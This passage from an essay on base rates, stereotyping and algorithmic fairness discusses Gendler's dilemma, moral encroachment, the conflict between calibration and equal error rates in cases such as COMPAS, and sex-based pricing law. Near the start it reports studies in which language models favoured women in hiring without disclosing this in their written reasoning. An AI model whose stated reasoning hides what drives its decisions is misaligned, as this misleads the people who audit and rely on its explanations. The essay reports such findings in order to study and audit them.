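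A model's beliefs are also hard to identify, because it may state one estimate when asked directly and rely on something else when it decides. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that five of seven models favored women in hiring decisions without mentioning this preference in their written reasoning. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals that affected hiring decisions differed between demographic groups, although hiring rates did not differ significantly. Before treating a model's stated estimate as the cause of its decisions, an auditor should therefore check that changing the estimate also changes the decisions.

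Arrow's objection to Becker also depends on employers differing, so that unprejudiced firms can hire the good workers others reject. Companies that use the same model, or models with similar biases, may all reject the same people. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared hiring decisions by models from ten providers. Post-training made models better at selecting qualified applicants but 3.6% less likely to hire older workers. The models systematically excluded between 12.2% and 21.7% of applicants, depending on the demographic group. If most employers relied on these models, few would be left to hire the rejected applicants and discover that the models had underestimated them.

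## Moral objections to accurate generalisations

Phelps's employer holds true beliefs about two groups and reasons correctly from them, yet turns down applicants whose test scores would have got them the job if they had belonged to the other group. Many people think this wrongs the applicants. Philosophers disagree about whether only the employer's action is morally wrong, or whether a belief can also be morally wrong even when accurate statistics support it.

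### Gendler's dilemma

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman gave him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all the attendants were black. Gendler (2011) points out in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* that, whatever else the woman did wrong, she had not neglected the base rate. If the club had 50 black attendants and 2 black members, a black man picked at random there would have a 50 in 52 chance, or 96%, of being an attendant.

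Gendler's argument has five steps:

1. In an unequal society, some traits really are more common in one group than in another.
2. A rational person takes these base rates into account, as people in the taxicab problem failed to do.
3. Human minds store what they learn about groups as automatic associations, which come up even in people who reject them.
4. People who reject an association pay a mental price for having it.
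5. A person who wants to treat everyone equally must therefore either ignore relevant facts or keep paying that price.

For the fourth step, Gendler relies on three lines of psychological research. People take in less detail from faces of another race. They do worse on hard tests after being reminded of a stereotype about their own group. White students who had just talked to a Black student did worse on a test of mental control than those who had talked to a white one, especially if they were quick to link Black faces with negative words. Gendler's "sad conclusion" is that racial inequality seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

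People need mental effort to suppress an association, but we need not assume that a language model does, so only the other part of the dilemma applies to models, which is the loss of accuracy from ignoring base rates.

The evidence that people ignore base rates for moral reasons is ambiguous. Gendler describes experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which participants accepted insurance prices based on a neighbourhood's risk, but many rejected them after learning that the risky neighbourhoods also differed in racial make-up. Gendler treats this as self-censorship, but a participant could believe every figure and still think the prices unfair. Gendler allows for someone who considers the figures and then discounts them when setting a price, and that person hasn't ignored the base rates.

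In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, Basu reports an objection from Jennifer Saul, who worries that calling anti-racism irrational supports a political story in which anti-racists refuse to face facts. Her worry is a reason to state the dilemma carefully, but it doesn't show that any of the five steps is false.

### Accurate statistics that lead to inaccurate judgments

Some philosophers have replied to Gendler by looking for an ordinary reasoning error in how people use accurate statistics. Munton (2019) argues in *Beyond accuracy* that a statistical belief comes with assumptions about the circumstances in which the figure would hold, and that these assumptions can be false even when the figure is right. Gardiner, who discusses this argument in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, gives the example of someone who knows that Black Americans commit disproportionately more violent crime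 and takes this to show something about their nature. If marginalisation and oppression cause the difference, that person will wrongly expect it to persist in a society free of both.

The beacon surveyor example shows the same error in a harmless case. Women are 20% of all surveyors but half of those who joined in the last five years. A planner who uses the accurate figure of 20% to predict the share of women among next year's recruits will probably be 30 points too low. Some arguments for racial profiling and for affirmative action also project a statistic from the past to the future, and *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* argues that this step is much harder to justify than it looks.

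Munton's objection does not apply to someone who uses a figure only where it holds. The woman at the Cosmos Club, for example, extended what she knew to one more man in the same building on the same evening. The flaw Munton describes also affects beliefs about harmless subjects such as the heights of trees, so something else, perhaps the consequences, must explain why mistakes about people seem worse.

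Puddifoot (2017) offers a different reply in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, using the example of Farah and Timothy. They live in a society where few senior scientists are women, and both automatically picture a scientist as a man. Each sits on a panel that is choosing a junior researcher who might one day lead the field. Farah has the applicants' sex removed from the forms, while Timothy sees it. Puddifoot argues that Timothy often has no advantage in accuracy, even though his associations reflect a real pattern, because stereotyping has other effects that make people less likely to base their judgement on the facts.

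Suppose that 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants would become leaders, and that one woman has a record eight times as common among future leaders as among other applicants. By Bayes' rule, her chance of becoming a leader is 67%. If there are as many men as women, Farah starts from the overall rate of 35% and arrives at 81%, which is 14 points too high. Timothy starts from the correct 20%, but if the stereotype leads him to treat the record as only twice as common among future leaders, he arrives at 33%. He is then further from the truth than Farah, even though he used the right base rate and she ignored it.

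Whether real people resemble Timothy is a question for psychology, and Puddifoot claims only that stereotyping often does more harm than good to accuracy. The argument also concerns automatic associations, so it is no reason for a careful statistician to leave out the base rate if they can keep it separate from the rest of the evidence. An auditor can test a language model for the distortion directly, as Wang and colleagues did when they found that models gave different groups different credit for the same skills.

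### Moral costs as a reason to demand more evidence

In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger argues that the woman at the club had too little evidence, given what she risked. To accept a claim, in Bolinger's sense, is to stop considering that it might be false and rely on it when deciding what to do. When the evidence is merely statistical, accepting a claim is rational only if being certain of it wouldn't change which action is best.

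By handing the man the ticket, the woman saves a little time if he is an attendant and insults him if he is a member. At odds of 50 to 2, this makes sense only if the insult is less than 25 times as bad as waiting for somebody in uniform. A single insult might pass that test. But suppose members make the same assumption 1,000 times a year, spread evenly over the 52 black men in the club. They will be wrong about 38 times, an error rate below 4%, and all the errors will fall on the same two men, about 19 each. Bolinger argues that such a pattern deprives people of opportunities to be seen as having authority or status, and that anyone who knowingly adds to it does a more serious wrong than the single insult suggests.

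The argument also explains why a court shouldn't hold a company liable on the basis of market share alone. If the Blue Bus Company runs 90% of a town's buses, it probably owns the unidentified bus that injured someone. But a court that always ruled on that basis would make the company pay for all such accidents, including those its competitor caused. An eyewitness who is right 80% of the time makes more mistakes, but they don't all harm the same company.

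Bolinger's account permits some assumptions. A bored guest walking towards Franklin may accept that he is an attendant if the guest will notice his missing nameplate and realise the mistake before speaking. If Franklin comes to a Halloween party in a staff uniform, he has little reason to complain when somebody hands him a coat check. The account is least convincing when it makes one person's justification depend on strangers' habits. Two women could make the same assumption from identical evidence about identical clubs, and only the one whose society commonly makes that mistake would be unjustified.

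Basu reaches a similar conclusion from everyday cases where the stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. If your wife says she thinks the bank is open on Saturdays, that is enough evidence to believe it when nothing depends on it, but not when a late deposit will cost you overdraft fees. Basu argues that moral risks also raise the amount of evidence needed, a view called *moral encroachment*. For example, a customer leaving a restaurant sees a black man outside and takes him for a valet, knowing that 90% of the valets there are black. On Basu's view, this belief needs more evidence than a similar belief without moral risks.

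The customer in the example has less evidence than Basu suggests, because the share of valets who are black isn't the share of black men outside who are valets. If nine of the ten valets are black and 15 black customers are waiting for their cars, only 9 of the 24 black men outside are valets, or 38%. The customer has committed the base-rate fallacy, and no moral argument is needed to fault the belief. With just one black customer outside, the figure would be 90%, and moral encroachment would matter. If the moral risk raised the threshold for justified belief from 90% to 99%, the required odds would rise from 9:1 to 99:1. The customer would then need further evidence, such as a valet's jacket, that was 11 times as likely if the man was a valet as if he was a customer.

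Basu admits that nearly every belief about another person could become high-stakes, and accepts this as a consequence of a demanding morality. A harder problem is that moral considerations might also lower the threshold of evidence for a belief, as Basu suggests for testimony from victims of sexual assault. Without a rule for when the threshold rises or falls, people could adjust it to reach the conclusions they want.

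Babic and Johnson King (2019) try to leave the standards of rationality unchanged. In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, they describe a study of 500 women employed at universities, of whom 30% are faculty and 70% are administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start work at the local university. Bayes' rule doesn't require you to give her a 30% chance of being faculty, because your estimate also depends on the one you held before reading the study. They argue that if you think underestimating Mary is worse than overestimating her, you may rationally start with a higher estimate.

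One can describe a starting estimate as a number of imaginary women already met, then add the study's 150 faculty and 350 assistants. Babic and Johnson King start with 300 imaginary faculty and 100 imaginary assistants. The totals are then 450 of each, so Mary is equally likely to be faculty or an assistant. The table includes other starting points.

| Imaginary faculty / assistants | Estimate before the study | Estimate after it |
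|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 50% | 30.1% |
| 7 / 3 | 70% | 30.8% |
| 280 / 120 | 70% | 47.8% |
| 300 / 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 350 / 150 | 70% | 50% |

In their example, the person's attitude to error sets the starting estimate at 70%, although the 300 and 100 women they use give 75%. That is a small slip. A larger problem, seen in the table, is that moral concern for Mary may justify starting at 70% but doesn't determine how many imaginary women that figure should represent. If it represents ten, the study's data far outweigh them. To reach 50%, you would have to give 500 imaginary women as much weight as the 500 real ones.

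The result also meets the coherence standard better than the accuracy standard. If the study is a random sample of women like Mary, its standard error is about 2 points. Someone who gives every such woman a 50% chance of being faculty will be badly calibrated, because only about 30% of them will be. New employees may differ from existing staff, but that is a reason based on evidence, not on how morally bad a mistake would be. Babic and Johnson King leave open how generous a rational person's starting estimate may be, and accept that enough evidence would move anyone's estimate below 50%. They have shown that the rules of probability, taken alone, permit a generous estimate for Mary, but this resolves the dilemma only if being rational requires nothing beyond following those rules.

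### The case that only evidence counts

Gardiner defends *evidentialism*, the view that evidence alone determines whether a belief is justified, against moral encroachment. Suppose 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died. The evidence justifies believing that the bird was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow. Suppose also that a consultant visits an office where nearly all the women are administrative assistants, sees a woman in the corridor and concludes that she is an administrative assistant. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence in the same way, so we can fault the consultant without appealing to morality.

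Real cases also contain evidence that philosophers' descriptions leave out. Franklin was 80, he was hosting guests, and he wasn't in uniform, although every attendant was. Even if one attendant in a hundred were out of uniform at any moment, that would be an average of 0.5 of the 50 attendants, compared with two members. The chance that a black man in a suit was staff would then be 20%, not 96%. On these figures, the woman's mistake was to rely on race and overlook his clothes. Basu's version of the story removes the evidence from clothing by putting male staff and members alike in tuxedos, so the chance remains 96%. Gardiner could still object to believing outright that he was staff, but not to believing that he probably was.

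People also exaggerate what group differences imply about individuals. If 2 in 1,000 members of one group commit robbery and 1 in 1,000 members of another do, someone who becomes wary of a person from the first group is reacting to a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

Gardiner argues that moral encroachment has strange consequences. Suppose a waiter, Spencer, has good evidence that black diners tip less than others on average. If moral risk blocks only the unflattering belief, he may expect each diner who isn't black to tip above average but expect nobody to tip below it. That may be kind, but it doesn't seem like ideal reasoning. Extra evidence could also make a belief less justified. Suppose a man's clothes and behaviour give you good reason to think he belongs to a drug gang, and you then learn that all its members are Asian, as he is. The new fact supports the belief, but some versions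 of moral encroachment would forbid the belief because it now rests partly on race.

Another of Gardiner's examples is weaker. Most people have brown eyes, and the share is even higher among prisoners. Gardiner argues that, under moral encroachment, we may believe that a random person probably has brown eyes but not that a random prisoner does, because imprisonment is a morally serious subject. Bolinger's version doesn't imply this, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be, and a mistake about a prisoner's eye colour would do almost no harm.

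Gardiner adds that refusing to apply statistics to individuals can hide injustice. Unequal imprisonment is wrong partly because being black makes a particular person more likely to go to prison, and people must believe this to object to it.

If accurate, well-supported beliefs are innocent, Gardiner needs another explanation of why some of them seem racist. She locates the fault in the believer's wider understanding. More studies of tipping would not correct a waiter like Spencer if he despises black customers for tipping less, because he has failed to see that tips depend on income and local convention and reveal little about anyone's character.

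This explains more than a threshold for evidence can, but it also weakens the claim that evidence alone settles whether a belief is faulty. Gardiner counts a belief as faulty if the person fails to interpret it through a morally appropriate understanding. A defender of moral encroachment could reply that this still uses morality to assess the belief. Gardiner answers that a contemptuous understanding is itself badly supported by the evidence, which is plausible for Spencer but harder to establish for every case of contempt.

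### Estimating, believing, saying and acting

We can reduce much of this disagreement by distinguishing four things a person can do with a statistic. One example is the club where everyone wears a tuxedo and a woman wants her coat.

She may believe there is a 96% probability that the nearest black man is an attendant. Munton's objection applies if she has taken the figure from a different club, and Puddifoot's applies if the figure distorts how she interprets his manner. Babic and Johnson King would allow her a lower estimate. Bolinger doesn't object to the 96% if she is justified in treating black men at the club as the relevant reference class, because someone who holds a probability still allows for being wrong and can keep looking for evidence. Some philosophers think that even a probability can wrong a person, but she has not reduced him to his group if she remembers the 4% chance that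 he is not an attendant.

If she accepts outright that he is an attendant, she stops allowing for the 4% chance that he isn't. Bolinger, Basu and Gardiner all condemn this. Bolinger and Basu think the moral harm of a mistake means she needs more evidence, while Gardiner thinks ordinary statistics like these rarely justify more than "probably". Bolinger and Gardiner disagree about harmless cases. Bolinger thinks someone reading an old court file may accept that the Blue Bus Company caused an accident, because nothing depends on it, but Gardiner thinks the belief still goes beyond the evidence.

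The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* argues that asserting something requires knowledge, which statistics alone can't provide, so saying "he's an attendant" on that basis would be improper even if it turned out to be true. Generalisations that give no figure are riskier still. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although few mosquitoes do, and the psychologists Bian and Cimpian stress that such generic beliefs follow rules far removed from the statistics, for social groups as well as for insects. If a model writes "beacon surveyors are men" rather than "80% of beacon surveyors are men", it is therefore making a quite different claim, which a reader may take to be about what men and women are suited to.

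Moral objections apply most directly to actions, and evidentialists can agree with everyone else about those. The woman can believe the 96% figure and still ask politely whether the man works there. In the Prindle Institute's example, a judge treated a Black lawyer named Stevenson as the defendant. A belief about what was likely might have justified a polite question, but not the way the judge behaved. Similarly, suppose 500 people watch an event that sold 25 tickets. Each spectator is 95% likely to have got in without paying, but fining them all would punish 25 people who paid.

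Separating these steps removes much of Gendler's dilemma, because an accurate estimate doesn't force anyone to treat people unfairly. Part of the dilemma remains because an insurer, unlike the woman, can't wait for more evidence. It has to charge some price today, and that price will either reflect the difference in risk or ignore it.

### Removing bias from language technology

Deery and Bailey (2022) apply the dilemma to language technology in *The Bias Dilemma*. They distinguish descriptive accuracy, representing things as they are, from normative correctness, representing them as they ought to be. The iBlur, an imaginary camera that blurs anything immoral in a picture, would be useless to police investigating a robbery because it would blur the robber's face. Similarly, a speech-recognition program should transcribe a sexist remark word for word, but a chatbot should never offer the same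 remark as advice.

The dilemma arises when an output is harmful because it is accurate. In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. An image search that shows 5 women in 100 pictures may reinforce the idea that executives are men. Its results reach many people, some of whom write text that trains later models. A search that shows more women avoids this but hides the shortage from people who might want to change it. Deery and Bailey don't think either choice is always right.

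The dilemma covers fewer cases than it might seem to. Van der Linden and colleagues found that four models made most chefs women, though women are 23% of chefs in reality, and correcting that error wouldn't discard any fact about chefs. Deery and Bailey also use "accurate" for models that match how people write. Their main example is a set of word embeddings that completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". This may match a pattern in the training text, but that doesn't make it accurate about the world. If a developer removed the association, a researcher studying sexism in language would lose useful information, but an employer sorting job applications would not.

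Deery and Bailey propose that developers should usually leave the model alone and control its outputs instead. They point out that, according to work by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, attempts to remove gender bias from embeddings have mostly hidden it. They add that changing a model can make it worse at tasks that depend on accurate representations. One model also serves many purposes. A user who asks how many executives are women needs an accurate figure, but a user who wants a picture for a careers poster may not.

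Deery and Bailey's comparison with human bias supports a slightly different policy. Orchestras reduced hiring bias by having musicians play behind a screen, which Deery and Bailey describe as control at the output stage. But the screen controls the input, because it changes the information the judges receive. The equivalent for a model that ranks job applicants is to remove names from the applications before it reads them, which may work better than correcting its scores afterwards.

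Deery and Bailey give another example of what can go wrong when developers correct a model's outputs. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and in 2018 Google Translate began to offer both versions of sentences such as "he is a doctor". But when they translated "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, the second sentence became "She is a nurse". The correction worked for isolated sentences, but the association remained in the model and produced a mistake even though the word "brother" had made the nurse's gender clear.

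Output controls can also miss a bias that shows only across many outputs. A filter that checks 100 descriptions of beacon surveyors one at a time will pass them all, even if every surveyor is male, because no single description is objectionable. To detect the bias, the developer has to measure many outputs together. Companies that build products on models trained by others would each need to repeat this work, often without knowing which biases the original developer had found.

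Deery and Bailey are right that developers shouldn't delete accurate information to prevent one harmful use of it. But their proposal suggests a stricter choice between changing the model and controlling its outputs than developers face. Post-training changes the model, but it can alter the stories and pictures the model produces without erasing the facts it gives when asked. An auditor can check this by asking the model for the relevant figure before and after post-training.

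## Choosing a fairness criterion when groups differ

A developer who controls a model's outputs still has to decide which outputs are fair. For programs that predict individual behavior, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, researchers have proposed statistical criteria that compare results for two groups. These criteria don't apply directly to a chatbot's stories, because no later event shows whether the model was right about an invented character. Even for predictions, some of the criteria conflict when the groups' base rates differ.

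### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

Suppose a program labels defendants as high or low risk, and researchers later find out which of them reoffended.

*Equal selection rates*, also called demographic parity, require the program to label the same share of each group high risk. The criterion doesn't depend on whether the labels are right, so a program that labels people at random can meet it. A program that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would fail it if one group reoffended more than the other.

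The *equal error rates* criterion requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.

*Calibration within groups* applies to programs that give probabilities. It requires, for example, that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend in each group. The nearest equivalent for a program with two labels is equal precision, which requires the same share of high-risk labels to be correct in each group.

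Different people have reason to care about different criteria. Patty and Penn point out that a qualified job applicant may care most about the chance that a qualified person gets hired, which depends on the false negative rate. The employer may care more about precision, the share of hires who turn out to be qualified.

### Why the criteria conflict

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that American defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups.

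Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true and that the first largely followed from the second. In a group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*, *pN* people reoffend, and the program correctly labels (1 − FNR)*pN* of them high risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. If the precision is *v*, there are (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* incorrect high-risk labels for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

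FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk labels | 50 | 20 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 40 | 16 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
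| False negative rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The program looks fair by precision because a high-risk label is correct four times out of five in both groups. But it looks biased by false positive rates, since someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B. This can happen even if the program doesn't use group membership and evaluates everyone's evidence correctly. Group A has more high-risk labels and therefore more mistaken ones, and those mistakes fall on a smaller number of people who don't reoffend.

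Equal precision doesn't make the program fully calibrated, because a low-risk label is wrong for 20% of the people who get it in group A and for 5% in group B. An auditor who checks only the high-risk labels would miss this difference.

The developer could equalise the error rates by wrongly labelling 12 more people in group B high risk. The false positive rate would then be 20% in both groups, but half of group B's high-risk labels would be wrong, and nobody in group A would be better off. The developer could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep its precision at 80%, but the program would miss 80% of the people in group A who reoffend.

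In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A model with equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups would have to have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual false negative rate was lower for black defendants, which widens the gap.

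The gap can still lead to unequal sentences. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants longer sentences. If a high-risk label added 12 months to a sentence in the example above, people who would not have reoffended would serve 1.8 months more on average in group A than in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They combined calibration within groups with two balance conditions, which require the average score of people who reoffend to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If people who reoffend have an average score of *x* and the others have an average score of *y*, then in each group:

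*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, so *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *y* ÷ (1 − *x*)

The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same for both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, in which *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so the division is impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to scores from any source, including a human judge.

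### Hedden's argument that only calibration survives

If no imperfect predictor can meet all the criteria when base rates differ, then either every such predictor is unfair or fairness doesn't require all the criteria. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) defends the second view with an imaginary case. Each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. A program reads the label, reports it as a risk score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. The table assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

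| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 | 10 |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

No program could predict the coin flips better than this one, which never considers which room a person is in. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Yet it satisfies only one of the eleven criteria he examines, calibration within groups, even though the rooms have equal base rates. The program makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 50%, much as the employer in Phelps's model learns less from a noisier test.

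Hedden grants that unequal error rates may still be evidence that something is wrong, and that calibration may not be enough to make a predictor fair. He also concedes that calibration can conflict with ignoring group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that those in room A had a 10% chance of heads and those in room B a 30% chance, a calibrated program would have to use the room in its predictions.

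In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a program estimates a defendant's risk from other people's records. They think judging someone by other people's behaviour needs extra moral justification, which might include equal error rates. Hedden's second version of the case partly answers this objection. In it, a calibrated program predicts real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and only the assignment to rooms is random. The rooms' error rates can still differ without anyone being worse off because of their room. But the members of room A have no history of oppression as a group, and Viganò and colleagues are right that a case about random rooms can't settle what fairness between racial groups requires.

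*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) disputes the usual reason for preferring calibration, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whatever a person's group. The objection is the reference-class problem again, since a score calibrated within some groups will be miscalibrated within others unless it predicts perfectly. Among the trainee surveyors, 90% of those who took the preparatory course passed the licensing exam, against 30% of the others. If half of each sex took the course, a score of 60% for every trainee would be calibrated by sex, but 30 points too low for those who took the course and 30 points too high for those who didn't.

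Hu's objection shows that calibration by sex doesn't make a score right for an individual woman. It isn't a reason to prefer equal error rates, though, because, Hu argues, the same reference-class problem affects every attempt to infer fairness to individuals from group statistics. An auditor can respond by testing calibration for more groups, especially those defined by information the program could have used.

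Another reply concerns a weaker form of calibration, in which a score must correspond to the same actual rate in both groups but need not equal that rate. Suppose that in each group, 50% of people with a score of 80% reoffend, as do 40% of those with a score of 20%. If 80 of 100 people in one group have the high score and 20 of 100 in the other do, the average scores are 68% and 32%. The actual rates are 48% and 42%, so the scores turn a 6-point difference into a 36-point one. *Reevaluating COMPAS* describes Benjamin Eva's 2022 argument that fairness therefore requires *base rate tracking*, meaning that differences in average scores must match differences in base rates. Full calibration guarantees this because it makes each group's average score equal its base rate.

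Other philosophers doubt that one criterion fits every case. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating calibration is unfair in some contexts but not others. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people don't normally think a hiring process is unfair just because it lacks calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker version of calibration that is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ.

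Hedden argues convincingly that unequal error rates alone don't show that a predictor is unfair, but he says he is less concerned with the decisions people make from its predictions. A court that adds 12 months to a sentence because of a risk score must also justify the harm to people who would not have reoffended, and showing that the scores are calibrated is not enough. If the court used the same scores to decide who gets help finding work, a false positive would do much less harm.

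### Whether the records show people as they are

All the calculations so far treat the records as correct. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes what a decision-maker wants to know, such as an applicant's ability, from what the records contain, such as exam scores. Nobody can observe ability directly, so the decision-maker has to assume something about how it relates to the scores.

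One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records show people almost as they are. A fair procedure should then treat people with similar records similarly, even if one group does worse overall. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same abilities and that society or the test causes any large difference in their records. Equal selection rates are then the appropriate criterion. But if this second assumption is false, Friedler and colleagues warn that equal selection rates discriminate against members of the group that really performs better.

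Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, add a requirement that the gap between the groups' selection rates must be no larger than the real difference between them. If the groups are really equal, this again requires equal selection rates. If the records are accurate, Yeom and Tschantz argue that it supports equal error rates. To see why, write a group's selection rate as:

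FPR + *p* × (1 − FNR − FPR)

When two groups have the same false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR), the difference between their selection rates equals the difference between their base rates multiplied by 1 − FNR − FPR. That factor is always between −1 and 1, so the gap in selection rates can't be larger than the gap in base rates.

Equal precision does not give this protection, and neither does full calibration once someone applies a cut-off. Suppose everyone in one group has a 51% risk, everyone in the other has a 49% risk, and the program reports both figures correctly. If a court detains people whose risk is above 50%, it will detain all of one group and none of the other. A model exaggerates a difference in the same way when it describes 100 surveyors and makes them all men, although 20% of surveyors are women.

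Evidence can help us choose between the two assumptions. Suppose records show 30% of one group and 20% of another committing a new offence after release. If police catch 60% of reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second, half of each group reoffends, and the recorded difference comes entirely from policing. If they catch 60% in both, the real rates are 50% and about 33%. If they catch 60% and 50%, the real rates are 50% and 40%, which fits neither assumption. Yeom and Tschantz propose a family of intermediate assumptions for such cases, using a number to represent how biased the records are.

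Surveys of victims or anonymous surveys of offenders could help estimate how many offences police miss. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. For exams, researchers can check whether questions work differently for different groups. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that some verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, worked differently for African-American students.

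Better measurement can't settle every disagreement. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which groups may differ in ability when they apply to college, but the college should disregard differences that come from circumstances such as poor schools. Someone who holds this view could accept that the exam measures current ability perfectly and still want equal selection rates. The dispute is then about what colleges should reward.

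### Laws that forbid accurate generalisations

The law sometimes requires decision-makers to disregard a group difference that everyone accepts is real. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid equal monthly pensions to men and women with the same age, salary and length of service. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department made them pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than comparable men.

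In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women live longer than men on average but ruled that charging female employees more for their pensions was illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. Many women die younger than the average man, and those women had taken home less pay without drawing a pension for longer. The Court held that even a true generalisation about a class doesn't justify disadvantaging a person to whom it doesn't apply.

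The department replied that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would subsidise women's pensions. The Court answered that group insurance always contains subsidies. Healthy workers pay for the care of sick ones, and unmarried workers pay towards pensions for married ones, and only habit makes these subsidies seem fairer than one from men to women. The Court's argument is persuasive about fairness, but equal contributions still violate calibration by sex, because the same payment goes with a higher expected cost for a woman than for a man.

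The Court limited its ruling. It refused to order refunds for past contributions, partly because pension managers could reasonably have believed the charge was legal. It also said an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let them buy whatever pension the open market offered. Five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) ruled that employers could not themselves offer plans that paid women less per month for the same contributions.

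European law reached a similar result for private insurance by different reasoning. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same premiums in new contracts from December 2007. But it let member states permit proportionate differences where accurate, regularly updated statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance, and a consumer association and two individuals challenged it.

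In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Council of the European Union argued that charging men and women different premiums would not treat like cases differently, because the two groups might present different risks. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that, under the directive, men and women were comparable for this purpose. An exemption allowing different premiums with no time limit therefore worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment, and the Court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

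The American justices based their decision on the fact that group averages don't fit every individual, while the European judges held lawmakers to a principle the lawmakers had already adopted. Neither court found an error in the statistics, so better data would not have made either practice lawful.

### Neutral rules with unequal results

Both cases concerned rules that mentioned sex. American law calls this *disparate treatment* and distinguishes it from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral rule leads to worse results for one group. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) describes the four-fifths rule, a guideline from the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Under this rule, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of disparate impact. An employer who hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants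 fails the test, because 35 ÷ 50 is only 70%. The practice can still be legal if it is sufficiently related to job performance, so the law doesn't always require equal selection rates.

Correcting a disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. Patty and Penn describe *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no black candidates would have been promoted. Nineteen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. A developer who sets a lower cut-off for one group to equalise selection rates could face the same objection.

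In April 2025, the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order could not repeal Title VII, which has expressly covered disparate impact since Congress amended it in 1991, so workers could still bring their own cases.

The European counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination, which the 2004 directive also bans unless it is objectively justified. A car insurer that charges by annual mileage may still collect more from men on average if men drive further. The Test-Achats ruling does not forbid this, because a woman who drives as far pays the same.

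## Setting the target for each kind of request

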